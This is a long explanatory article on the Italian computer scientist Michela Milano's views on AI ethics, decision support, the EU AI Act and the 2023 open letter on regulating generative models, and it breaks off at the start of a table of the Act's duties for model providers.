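# Michela Milano on AI ethics, trustworthy AI and European regulation

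## Who Michela Milano is and the European rules she discusses

Michela Milano is a computer scientist and full professor at the University of Bologna who works on artificial intelligence (AI) that helps people make decisions. She has directed Alma AI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, and since October 2024 has directed the Center for Digital Society at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research foundation in Trento. She has advised the Italian government on its national AI strategy. Between 2021 and 2026, Milano spoke publicly about how engineers should design AI and how Europe should regulate it. During that period, the European Union negotiated, adopted and then began to amend the AI Act, its main law on AI.

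### Research and posts

Some of Milano's research is in constraint programming, a way of solving problems in which the programmer states the unknowns and the conditions they must meet, and a general-purpose solver searches for an answer. In a hospital's nurse rota, for example, the unknowns are who works each shift, and the conditions might be that every ward has two nurses and that nobody works a morning shift after a night shift. The solver finds a rota that meets every condition or shows that none exists, and it can also look for the cheapest one. Milano edited the journal *Constraints* and sat on the executive committee of the field's association, according to FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* (2024), the foundation's announcement of her appointment.

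Much of this work serves decision support, meaning software that shows people their options and the consequences and leaves the choice to them. According to *Michela Milano*, a biography by the event organiser Womentech, Milano coordinated ePolicy, an EU-funded project on public policy-making that ran from 2011 to 2014. The biography also lists her as a partner in DAREED, a project from 2013 to 2016 on a "decision advisor" for energy-efficient districts.

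The method matters for her later arguments about ethics because whoever programs a rota solver has to write down each condition, so a head nurse can read the rules, dispute one and have it changed. A neural network has no such list, because training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights to fit examples, and people struggle to work out rules from those weights. Milano's own systems combine reasoning, learning and optimisation, so they only partly have the benefit of readable rules. Her recent papers also treat ethical requirements as technical problems. The publications on her University of Bologna staff page, *Michela Milano*, include a 2026 taxonomy of techniques for reducing bias, a 2024 method for keeping fairness stable in access to education, and several studies of the carbon footprint of recommender systems.

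Alma AI dates from 2020. According to Womentech, it includes 28 departments and more than 400 researchers, so it is more a university-wide network than a single laboratory. A university staff page for the 2024–25 academic year still named Milano as head of Alma AI, as does FBK's current biography, FBK Magazine's *Michela Milano*. The Center for Digital Society in Trento has about 75 researchers and works with public administrations and companies. Milano was also vice-president of EurAI, the association of Europe's national AI societies. Her biographies do not say when she held that post, but she had left it by 2022, when a conference programme, GARR's *Michela Milano*, listed it in the past tense.

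### Advisory roles and interests

Milano sat on two expert groups that helped write Italy's AI strategy. The ministry for economic development (MISE) chose the first group's 30 members, who met six times between January and May 2019. Their report, MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2019), did not bind the government. Its introduction proposes a strategy with the individual at the centre "rather than the machine". A later passage notes that AI is broader than machine learning, and that planning and decision support allow systems whose workings an expert can check. Both areas are close to Milano's own field, but with 30 authors there is no way to tell whether she wrote the passage.

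The second group did its work in 2021, although FBK dates it to 2022. Three ministries created it in July 2021 to update the strategy and fit it to Italy's post-pandemic recovery plan, as CNR's *Intelligenza Artificiale, nasce il Gruppo di Lavoro sulla Strategia Nazionale* (2021) reported. Its nine members had a purely advisory role. The resulting programme, the Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024* (2021), appeared on 24 November 2021. Its 24 policies include funding for research on trustworthy AI and help for companies that need to certify riskier products. The biographies probably give 2022 because it is the first year the programme covers.

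Milano belongs to the Italian delegation on the programme committee for Cluster 4 (digital technology, industry and space) of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. Member states' delegates give their opinion on the European Commission's funding plans before the Commission adopts them. The open letter *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (November 2023) lists the role beside her name, and FBK still lists it.

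Milano speaks as a researcher, as an adviser to governments and as the head of institutes that compete for funding, and a reader needs to know which role she is speaking in. She draws on her own research when she discusses what a decision-support model can do, but not when she discusses what a regulation costs a small company, although lawyers work in her institutes. The strategies she helped to write are collective texts, so they are better evidence of the ideas she was willing to work with than of her own views.

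Milano's connections to research funding call for more care in reading her arguments. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2021 University of Bologna interview, she listed "seizing funding opportunities" and collaborating with businesses among Alma AI's purposes, and offered the institute as a "privileged partner" for studying and testing the EU's planned regulation. According to FBK, she has raised more than €18 million in research funds. The 2021 programme recommended that Italy organise AI research as a hub with regional "spokes", and by November 2023 Milano headed a spoke of FAIR, a research partnership financed from the recovery plan. This is not improper, and in a country with few senior AI researchers, the same people will often both advise on research funding and receive it. But when the director of such an institute argues that Europe should invest in trustworthy AI, or that companies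 need help to comply with the law, her institute stands to gain if the argument succeeds.

Her interests are also mixed. Stricter rules create demand for research on compliance, while the companies that work with her institutes may prefer lighter ones. FBK also lists two Google research awards, from 2012 and 2016, yet in a letter she signed in 2023, she called for binding rules on the largest AI developers. Knowing these interests helps a reader decide where to ask for outside evidence, but not whether she is right.

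### Human-centred AI and trustworthy AI

Human-centred AI is AI that supports people's decisions and interests while people keep control. Milano applied the idea to her own research in 2021, when she described decision-making models that "help decision-makers without taking their place". The definition is a loose test for a real system, since nearly any developer can claim to serve people's interests. It can also be used to support a wide range of political aims. The first recital of the AI Act gives human-centred AI as an aim of the Union. In an interview with Ruffilli (2026), *Lo Stato deve dotarsi di tecnologie*, the legal scholar Giovanni De Gregorio cited that recital in support of an Italian government decree that covers real-time biometric recognition.

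The EU's notion of trustworthy AI is more specific. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turn them into seven requirements. Milano put all seven on a slide in a lecture of January 2023, Milano (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*. They are easiest to grasp through a single case, such as software that proposes the order in which a hospital should call patients for surgery:

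- Human agency and oversight: a surgeon can see the proposed order and overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety: the software still behaves sensibly when a test result is missing or someone has mistyped it.
- Privacy and data governance: the hospital checks that the records are accurate and lets only authorised staff see them.
- Transparency: staff can find out why one patient moved ahead of another, and patients know that software played a part.
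- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: patients from a poorer district do not wait longer merely because they saw doctors less often in the past.
- Societal and environmental wellbeing: the hospital considers how much energy the system uses and what it does to the work of the staff.
- Accountability: an auditor can reconstruct what happened, and a patient who comes to harm knows who must answer for it.

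These requirements can conflict. The auditor wants detailed logs of each case, which means keeping more sensitive data. The hospital may have to record ethnicity to check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic group. The guidelines ask developers to weigh such conflicts openly and document the choice, but do not rank the requirements. The guidelines are also not binding, so a company could ignore all seven requirements without breaking the law, unless another statute covered the same ground.

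### The AI Act: risk tiers and original timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, made part of this programme compulsory. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in June 2024, so everything Milano said about it before then concerned a draft. The duties it imposes depend mainly on what a system is used for, and much less on the technique inside it.

The Act prohibits practices in the top risk category because their risk is unacceptable. One is social scoring, in which a system rates people on their behaviour over time and the rating leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting. For example, an authority might refuse someone a benefit because of what they posted online.

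High-risk systems are the tier below the banned ones and include AI in listed sensitive uses such as hiring, education and access to credit. Software that ranks job applicants is a standard example. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, reach a suitable level of accuracy and security, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These rules turn several of the seven requirements into legal duties, but the Act leaves environmental wellbeing largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

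This tier matters most for Milano's field because leaving the final decision to a person is not enough to take a system out of it. The applicant-ranking tool stays high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The Act exempts some systems in the listed uses if they do only narrow or preparatory work and do not materially influence the outcome, but never if they profile individuals. Its article on human oversight also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A recruiter with forty seconds per file may accept every ranking. The phrase "without taking their place" would then fit the recruiter's formal role better than the way the decision is actually made.

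A lighter tier requires transparency. For example, the provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Everything else, such as an ordinary spam filter, poses minimal risk, and the Act adds no specific obligations for it. Foundation models, which are large models that other companies adapt to many uses, have separate rules outside these tiers.

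The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations were to begin in stages:

| Original date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions; a duty on companies to give staff who work with AI adequate knowledge of it |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for foundation models; national authorities; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for chatbots and for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring |
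| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

Not all of the later dates were kept. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and Ferrari (2026), in *Digital Omnibus e AI Act*, advised banks and insurers on how to use the additional time. Four Italian analysts, Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024), had already criticised the text in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*. They accepted that AI needed some regulation but found the Act long, tortuous and very hard to interpret, closer to a law that delegates the details than to a finished regulation. Someone can make this criticism and still support the Act's aims and all seven requirements.

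### The public record

Milano has made few public statements on these subjects, and most are short. The 2021 interview comes from her own university. GARR, Italy's research and education network, hosted a conference talk on European and Italian AI strategies in 2022, and the January 2023 slides come from a school of the municipality of Bologna. She signed the open letter of 26 November 2023 along with many other academics. The letter is evidence of a position she endorsed, but she may have written little or none of it.

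From October 2024, the material comes mainly from FBK. Milano's author page in FBK Magazine, the foundation's own publication, lists eight items dated up to May 2026. They include her appointment, a conversation about women in science, a conference on digital skills, an event on agriculture and two articles on compliance with AI rules. Some cover the foundation's projects more than Milano's opinions. For example, the September 2025 item marks ten years of a joint laboratory with the company Deda. None of the material from these years is an op-ed or a newspaper interview, where an editor might have asked for a longer argument or a journalist might have challenged a weak point.

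Even coverage that looks external can come from the same source. In May 2025 Milano moderated a panel at the Festival dell'Economia in Trento. The provincial government's press release, *Tecnologia, un'alleata dell'innovazione* (Provincia autonoma di Trento, 2025), and FBK Magazine's report, *Tecnologia alleata dell'innovazione?* (2025), came out on the same day. They open in almost identical words, including a line praising Milano's long commitment to ethical and inclusive technology, so they count as one account. The praise comes from whoever drafted the text. Milano's own contribution to the press release is a closing two-sentence quotation, in which she describes AI as "augmented intelligence", a tool that extends human intelligence and creativity.

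## The Alma AI interview and public lectures, 2021 to January 2023

Milano's fullest early statement on AI and society is an interview she gave to the University of Bologna about a year after Alma AI opened. The university published two versions. In the shorter one, published in English on 4 June 2021, Milano remarked that a European regulation on AI had "recently been introduced". She meant the draft AI Act, which the Commission had presented on 21 April 2021, according to a speech to parliament by Italy's then innovation minister (Colao 2022, *Audizione ministro Colao Intelligenza artificiale*). The longer version does not include this remark. Milano also spoke of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which the company announced at the end of November 2020, as fresh news. The interview therefore probably took place in early 2021, and somebody updated the English text before publication.

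The English version leaves out Amazon's recruiting software, a petition against autonomous weapons and a comparison with the film computer HAL 9000. It also leaves out Milano's view that AI would change more jobs than it removed, so its forecast is gloomier than the one she gave.

### Three kinds of model and one flood

In the interview Milano divided AI's products into three kinds of model. A descriptive model represents a system such as a factory, a city or an electricity grid as it is, including its parts and how they interact. A predictive model estimates how that system will behave. A decision-support model, Milano's speciality, works out what somebody could do but leaves the choice to them. Her examples were a politician choosing a mobility plan for a district or an energy strategy for a region, and a manager arranging staff shifts.

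She said that AI builds all three "from data", which understates the work of her own field. A decision-support model can use data on how many cars a road carries in an hour, but a person has to write in the plan's aim, because data cannot show whether it should be the fewest deaths, the lowest cost or the fairest treatment.

Two years later, in *Intelligenza Artificiale*, the slides for her January 2023 lecture in Bologna, Milano applied the scheme to a flood below the Warragamba dam, north-west of Sydney. The case involves 70,000 people in 50 residential zones, 10 reception centres, and a network of 458 roads and 125 junctions. Her descriptive model holds the road network, traffic flows, population density and historical records. Her predictive model simulates the water's arrival, and the decision-support model then produces evacuation plans.

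The slides give only this outline, but other researchers have published detailed work on the same valley. For *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning* (2020), the researchers simulated a one-in-100-year flood to find the deadline for leaving each area and the time at which each low road closes. If the simulation is an hour out, so is every plan that relies on it. Planners must then choose routes and departure times. A road network has far too many possible routes to list, so Pillac, Van Hentenryck and Even (2013), in *A Conflict-Based Path-Generation Heuristic for Evacuation Planning*, generated new ones only as the search needed them. *A Constraint Programming Approach for Non-Preemptive Evacuation Scheduling* (2015) uses Milano's own technique. Its solver takes the routes as given and decides when each area should start to leave and how many people per hour it should send, without overloading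 any road.

"Non-preemptive" means that an area keeps moving once it has started. Schedules that allow areas to stop and start again can be optimal on paper, but the researchers found them far from practical. This is a small example of what Milano called the human factor. Her slide lists panic, indecision, irrationality, selfishness, the survival instinct and the urge to protect others, and she wrote that plans must model all of this. Parents, for example, may drive towards a school to fetch their children when the plan has them driving the other way. A modeller can allow for such trips, or for households that leave late, but has few real disasters from which to estimate how common they are. Modelling behaviour can also be unfair. If planners expect one district to ignore the order to leave, the efficient choice is to give its road space to another district, which leaves less room for the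 residents who would have obeyed.

On her next slide, Milano writes that plans must also model an ethical component, and she lists rights, fairness, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and other values. She then asks whether ethics is universal and whether its principles are well defined and can be modelled, but the slide gives no answer.

An invented case, much smaller than hers, helps to separate the two. Suppose that 4,000 people and a care home with 200 residents share one road, which has room for 4,000 places before the water arrives. Each care-home resident needs an ambulance and slow loading, and so uses up five places. Three rules that a reasonable person might defend give these results:

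| Rule | Care-home residents saved | Others saved | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save as many people as possible | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Save the same share of each group | 160 | 3,200 | 3,360 |
| Take the most vulnerable first | 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 |

A programmer could write any of these rules in a line or two, so at least some ethical principles can be modelled. But more than one of them could be called "fair". Equal shares would save 640 fewer lives than the first rule, while the first rule leaves out everyone in the care home. The solver cannot settle people's disagreements about such choices, but it can show them what would be lost under each rule, which is a strong argument for Milano's view of decision support. This can work even if ethics is not universal, but somebody with the authority to do so must choose a rule and answer for it.

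Other items on her list fit less well. Transparency depends mostly on whether the authorities publish the rule, and privacy on how they collected the traffic data, so neither is a property of the evacuation plan itself. Giving a human the final say also changes little here, because an emergency chief with water a few hours away, like a recruiter with forty seconds per file, will probably accept the plan on the screen. The more important decision comes months earlier, when someone sets the objective, and the programmer will make it for officials and residents unless they take part then.

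### Deepfakes and biased hiring

When asked about malicious uses of AI, Milano began with deepfakes, synthetic images and videos that pass for real ones. She wanted researchers to study them so that software could recognise false images and remove false news from the web. By January 2023 she had added text and music to the list, and asked her audience whether people could still tell real from false.

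Deepfake detection is useful but has limits. Forgers can run their fakes through a public detector and keep the ones that pass. A genuine photograph of an old flood, labelled with yesterday's date, would also pass. Removing false news therefore requires judging whether claims are true as well as whether images are genuine, and Milano did not say who should do this.

On the same slide she warned that machines learn from data that may be skewed, and that they imitate people, who may not be a good example. In the longer version of the interview, she cited Amazon's recruiting software. According to Meo's lecture slides (2020), the system learned the profiles of people Amazon had hired over the previous ten years, nearly all of them men. Software that looks for what those recruits had in common will tend to favour men, even if nobody intended it. In Milano's view, developers who know about a bias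 can correct it in the model.

Deleting the applicant's sex from the data, the obvious correction, often fails because proxy variables, such as a women's college, a sports club or a gap in employment, can reveal it indirectly. Jeffrey Dastin, whose 2018 Reuters report Meo cites, wrote that Amazon's tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral to such terms, but this did not guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and the company eventually gave up the project.

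Developers can do better by keeping the applicant's sex in the training data and penalising the model whenever its scores favour one group. This deals with proxies nobody has thought of, so Milano's claim is partly right. But it requires the developer to hold sensitive data and choose a measure of fairness, and people disagree about which measure to use.

Her claim also depends on the bias being known. Meo's slides include COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high scores twice as often as white defendants. To discover this, they needed records of what the defendants later did. A company that rejects an applicant never learns how well that person would have done the job, so a bias in hiring can stay unknown for years.

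In *L'etica come specchietto per le allodole* (2023), the philosopher Daniela Tafani rejected technical repair more broadly, arguing that statistical systems by their nature neglect people at the margins, so engineers cannot solve the problem by fixing individual biases. A person can be disadvantaged for being unusual in ways that are irrelevant to the decision. Correcting for sex would not help a good candidate with an odd career, so Tafani's objection holds for individuals even where Milano is right about groups. It does not show that correcting for groups is pointless. Tafani also described AI ethics as a story that large technology companies pay for to avoid a ban. Milano's work on bias could serve that purpose, although she welcomed binding regulation in the same interview.

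### Autonomous weapons

Milano was firmer about weapons, calling a system that decides by itself when and whom to hit "extremely dangerous". In the longer version, she said she had signed a petition against such weapons. This was almost certainly the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, which lists "Michela Milano, Professor of intelligent systems, Deputy President of EurAI" as a signatory. Her 2023 slide mentions a petition with 2,400 experts and 150 companies. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) gave nearly the same figures, 2,400 individuals and more than 160 organisations, when the institute announced the pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. EurAI and the Italian AI association also signed as organisations. Milano's signature means that she must have held her EurAI post in July 2018 or later.

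The signatories objected to lethal autonomous weapons on moral and practical grounds. They argued that a machine should never decide to kill, because others, or nobody, would then carry the blame. They also argued that such weapons make killing easier and harder to trace, and that one group acting alone could start an arms race that the world lacks the means to control. They asked governments for international law against these weapons and, in its absence, promised not to take part in or support their development, manufacture, trade or use.

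The pledge is consistent with Milano's rule that models should advise and people should decide, and it has the same weakness. Conn defined the weapons as those that identify, target and kill without a person making the final decision, and excluded drones under human control. An officer's hasty approval of a list of targets would therefore be enough to keep a weapon outside the definition. The promise not to "support" development is also hard to apply to general research, because the pledge does not define where support begins. For example, an optimiser used to evacuate 70,000 people from a valley could also help an army to move troops.

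In her slide on the subject, Milano also notes that the Pentagon's "algorithmic warfare" effort had received tens of millions of dollars in the 2018 budget. By April 2018, according to Conn, 26 countries, including China, had announced support for some kind of ban, and the institute's page now lists 30. Researchers who withhold their own work cannot stop a state from hiring others.

### Jobs

In the English version of the interview, Milano said that, by McKinsey's estimate, 30% of jobs "will be lost to AI by 2030". On a 2023 slide, she wrote more cautiously that AI could eliminate 30% of jobs, and linked to McKinsey's report. Neither wording matches the estimate, which concerns hours of work rather than jobs. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What the future of work will mean for jobs, skills, and wages* quotes the report's estimate that between almost zero and 30% of the hours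 worked globally could be automated by 2030, depending on how fast employers adopt the technology.

A related McKinsey Global Institute briefing, *AI, automation, and the future of work*, also estimates how many workers automation would displace between 2016 and 2030. The middle scenario is about 15% of the global workforce, or 400 million people, while the fastest is 30%, or 800 million, and the slowest is 10 million. Many of these people would find other jobs, because McKinsey expected rising incomes, health care and investment to create demand for 555 to 890 million additional workers. Milano presented the highest estimate as a forecast and made it sound like a net loss of jobs, although it doesn't account for the new ones.

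She expected roles to change more than they disappeared, which is much closer to McKinsey's findings than the number she quoted. McKinsey judged that existing technology could fully automate only about 5% of occupations, but could automate about 30% of the activities in 60% of occupations. It repeated the main message after ChatGPT appeared. *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* (Confino, 2023) reports its forecast that automation would take over 30% of the hours worked in the United States by 2030 and push 12 million workers into new fields, without mass unemployment.

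Evidence from 2026 mainly concerns the speed of adoption, the factor behind McKinsey's wide range. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. These figures don't measure job losses, and adoption could still speed up before 2030, but so far they give little support to the fastest scenario.

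Milano's remedy was lifelong learning. McKinsey also recommended it, but noted that spending on training had been falling across the OECD countries for two decades. It also expected pressure on wages, because many of the growing occupations, such as teaching and nursing assistance, pay less than the office and factory jobs in decline. Lifelong learning would not prevent a bookkeeper who retrains as a nursing aide from earning less.

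### HAL 9000 and the distance to general intelligence

Milano thought AI was very far from HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that talks with a spaceship's crew and then turns on them. She regarded common sense and irony as distinctively human. But she did not dismiss general intelligence, saying there was "still a long way to go, but the direction is clear". Some systems already had superhuman abilities, for example in computer vision.

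ChatGPT came out between the interview and the 2023 lecture, and Milano opened her slides with it. She quoted a 16 January 2023 article from the Italian edition of Wired, which said the chatbot could converse as well as a human but struggled with the most basic algebra. She asked whether the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, was now out of date. On another slide, she described planning as trivial for humans and complex for machines, with a holiday as the example.

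Models in late 2026 can do far more than this. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

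So machines are no longer weak at algebra, and planning is no longer a safe example of a task they do badly. Her claim about irony and common sense is harder to assess because she proposed no test for either. Models mostly have common sense if it means answering everyday questions sensibly, but their performance on tasks may never show whether they understand a situation as a person does. Her judgement of the distance could have been fair in 2021, but she gave no timescale, and the distance shrank very quickly.

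### What Europe lacked

Milano named data first when asked what held AI back. She said data were often unavailable, of very poor quality or private. Privacy concerns were high in Europe and lower in some other parts of the world. She thought European law was right to limit what companies and researchers could do with personal data. She described the task as getting value from medical records and public administration data without violating privacy.

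Only one of her three complaints about data concerns privacy. If two hospitals record the same diagnosis differently, a looser privacy law will not make their records compatible. Her technical suggestion is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central computer, which combines them. The records never leave the hospital, which reduces the privacy risk, although the changes can still reveal something about the patients. Federated learning also does not fix records that are wrong or incompatible.

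On funding, Milano said that Italy and Europe lagged behind North America and Asia, and that research needed "guaranteed and continuous funding". She had an interest in saying so, but McKinsey's figures for 2016 support her on the size of the gap, with AI investment of $15 to $23 billion in the United States, $8 to $12 billion in Asia and $3 to $4 billion in Europe. They provide less evidence that funding needs to be continuous. Continuity matters because a laboratory that loses its grant after three years may also lose the people it trained.

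She also complained that Italian and European research was fragmented, and presented Alma AI as a local answer. She said that even researchers at the same university often found that "we speak completely different languages" about the same concept. For Europe, she pointed to AI4EU, a platform the EU launched in 2019 to gather AI resources in one place, and to StairwAI, a project Bologna coordinated that would let non-specialists query the platform in their native language. She was less worried about computing power, at least locally, because she estimated that Bologna had about 70% of Italy's supercomputing capacity.

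In 2021 Milano had talked mostly about what researchers lacked. A year later she turned to the companies that were supposed to use the research. GARR scheduled her talk on European and Italian strategy for 19 May 2022 in Palermo, in a session on AI and sustainability. According to her abstract, *Intelligenza Artificiale*, the talk would cover European projects and funding calls, Italy's measures to spread AI in industry and the public sector, and the barriers to its wide industrial use. The abstract does not specify the barriers, but a company with good data and a working model may still have nobody who can run it or who knows which rules apply.

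## The November 2023 open letter on generative models

By the autumn of 2023, European companies were building products on generative models made by other firms. The EU had nearly finished negotiating the AI Act, but negotiators disagreed about whether the makers of those models should have legal duties of their own. On 26 November, a group of mostly Italian researchers, including Milano, published an open letter asking the Italian government to support such duties.

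### The dispute in the final negotiations

The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by use, which was awkward for a model like GPT-4 that can both draft a poem and rank job applicants. The European Parliament wanted obligations for every developer of foundation models, according to the German AI Association (2023). Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, suggested tiers. Under its plan, as described in European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would have had to meet some transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones would have had to meet more.

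France, Germany and Italy rejected this. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a technical sheet with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limits and the results of bias studies. Companies could report breaches to a new governance body. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could create them later if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches.

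The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed this reversal to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies and warned that it could endanger the whole Act. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France both built foundation models. Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so its government had less of a foundation model industry to protect. It did have many small software companies that built on other companies' models.

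Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that the EU might break the deadlock by leaving foundation models to later implementing rules. He did not want that outcome, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules. The next full negotiating session was due on 6 December, ten days after the letter.

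### Who signed

In the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, the signatories tactfully asked the Italian government to "continue" working for clear rules on generative models, although it had circulated a paper opposing such rules eight days earlier.

Nine associations and institutions head the list, including the Italian AI association, the FAIR foundation and the AI laboratory of CINI, a consortium of Italian universities. Milano is the sixth person named, after Fosca Giannotti, Dino Pedreschi, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Nicu Sebe. The order is not alphabetical, so her position may mean she signed early or the organisers wanted her name to be prominent, but it doesn't show that she helped draft the letter. She sat on FAIR's scientific committee with Giannotti and Pedreschi, so she at least had professional ties to two of the people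 named before her.

Much of the letter concerns small businesses, but nearly all the signatories are academics. The exceptions include the founder of CoreTech, an Italian cloud provider. Some signatories were also likely to be subject to the rules themselves, such as Roberto Navigli, who coordinated FAIR's project on an Italian large language model.

### The upstream and downstream argument

The signatories began with the flaws of generative models, which they described as a recent and partly immature technology. They listed opaque training data, bias, unpredictable errors, usefulness for disinformation and answers that are hard to explain. They also mentioned "existential risks for democracy, science and work", but not human extinction. Bengio and Russell had both signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, so the omission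 probably reflects what a broader group could agree on. Milano's signature on the Italian letter is not evidence of her view on extinction.

The next step in the argument is that firms downstream cannot inspect or repair what they buy. Suppose a ten-person company in Modena sells a tool for screening CVs. The tool sends each CV over the internet to another company's model and turns the replies into a ranking. To test it, the company writes 500 pairs of CVs, identical except that one in each pair includes a year of parental leave. The tool shortlists 200 of the CVs without the leave and 150 of those with it.

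The company has therefore found a bias without seeing inside the model. It can delete the dates from each CV, tell the model to ignore gaps and run the test again. The signatories overstated the problem when they wrote that downstream firms have no control over the models in their products. But the company found this bias only because somebody thought of parental leave. It cannot search the training data for other patterns or retrain the model. If the developer replaces the model, the old test results may no longer hold.

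This lack of control makes it harder for the Modena company to comply with the AI Act. A CV-screening tool is a high-risk system and the company is its provider, so it must document how the tool works and show that it has dealt with bias. The signatories argued that without rules for model developers, small and medium-sized firms would carry the entire responsibility for complying with the Act. The company could ask for a contract that requires information about the training data, but a large developer has little reason to negotiate with such a small customer. It could also switch suppliers, which gives developers some incentive to be open, but only if a rival offers better information. The company also faces legal risks beyond the AI Act. *Generative AI in EU Law* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), a working paper written mostly by legal scholars at Milano's university, examines liability,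 privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

The signatories then dismissed model cards and voluntary codes as insufficient because nobody can enforce them. They said experience had "amply demonstrated" this, but gave no example. They also simplified the governments' proposal, in which model cards were compulsory and penalties could follow. The criticism still holds for the first years. A developer that left its model card half empty would have faced no penalty until the EU had observed repeated breaches, assessed them and set up a system of sanctions. The Modena company would have had to comply with its own duties in the meantime.

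The signatories concluded from these steps that "lean but certain" regulation of the models would shield European industry rather than hold it back. This follows only if the rules save downstream firms more than they cost upstream ones, a premise the signatories left largely implicit. The premise is plausible for documentation, because a developer can describe its training data once for thousands of customers who could not reconstruct the description themselves. It is less obvious for expensive safety tests that a CV-screening company may never need.

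The European Digital SME Alliance also advised the EU to regulate foundation models, and its advice is better evidence of what smaller firms wanted because it spoke for companies rather than professors. The alliance represented 45,000 businesses, according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), an appeal published on the same day as the Italian letter. The two appeals are not fully independent, since AI4People's president also signed the Italian one.

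### Milano's own statements on generative AI

The letter is the clearest evidence of Milano's position on generative AI from February 2023 to September 2024, though it is worded collectively. The closest statement in her own name is her January 2023 lecture, where she noted that universities in several countries, including the United States and Australia, had already banned some uses of ChatGPT. She mostly discussed what the chatbot could do and how people might misuse it, whereas the letter concerns who controls the model and who is accountable for it.

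It also complicates her 2021 claim that developers who know about a bias can correct it in the model. In the Modena case, the company that discovers the bias depends on another company to change the model, and that other company may never hear of the problem. Her earlier claim holds when one organisation builds the whole system, as her own research groups often do. With foundation models, someone has to pass the information along, and the letter calls for the law to require this.

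### Objections and replies

The three governments wanted European developers to catch up, and feared that heavy obligations would stop them. Industry groups shared this fear. In a joint statement on 23 November, DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), they pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI, against an EU target of 75% by 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) came from the EU.

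The second figure supports the objection better than the first. Most companies that don't yet use AI would be customers of a foundation model rather than makers of one, and some may be waiting for models they can trust. The cost to a small developer is a real problem, but it can be reduced. The Mozilla Foundation proposed combining tiers with exceptions, so that a small company or a non-profit releasing an open-source model could ask the authorities to waive certain duties. Tiers could have spared smaller European developers the heaviest duties, but the three governments opposed a two-tier approach, perhaps because they expected Mistral and Aleph Alpha to reach the upper tier.

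Another objection was that technology would overtake the rules. The same industry groups argued that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof", as Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023) reported. Google (2023) was more flexible, suggesting that any extra tier should depend on a model's performance across its capabilities. Performance is closer than size to what regulators care about, but a developer could dispute the choice of tests, which also become outdated quickly. The risk of outdated rules is a good reason to let regulators update the dividing line, but a weaker one for dropping duties such as describing the training data, which make sense for a model of any size.

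The most principled objection was that the Act should regulate uses. In DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a group of technology associations argued that rules for foundation models contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. They were right that risk depends on use. An invented fact harms nobody in a poem, but someone could lose a job over an invented criminal record in a job application. But rules on use require the Modena company to achieve a result without giving it the information it needs to do so. The signatories wanted duties on models in addition to the rules on uses, so the objection would be decisive only against a plan to replace the rules on uses. Bengio went further and called an exemption for foundation models contrary to "the European values of protecting the public", as quoted by Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models.

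### What the Act required of model providers

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the final Act contains binding rules for "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models. The table shows the main duties and what each gives the company in Modena.

| Duty of the model's provider | Models covered | What the CV-screening company gets |
|---|---|---|
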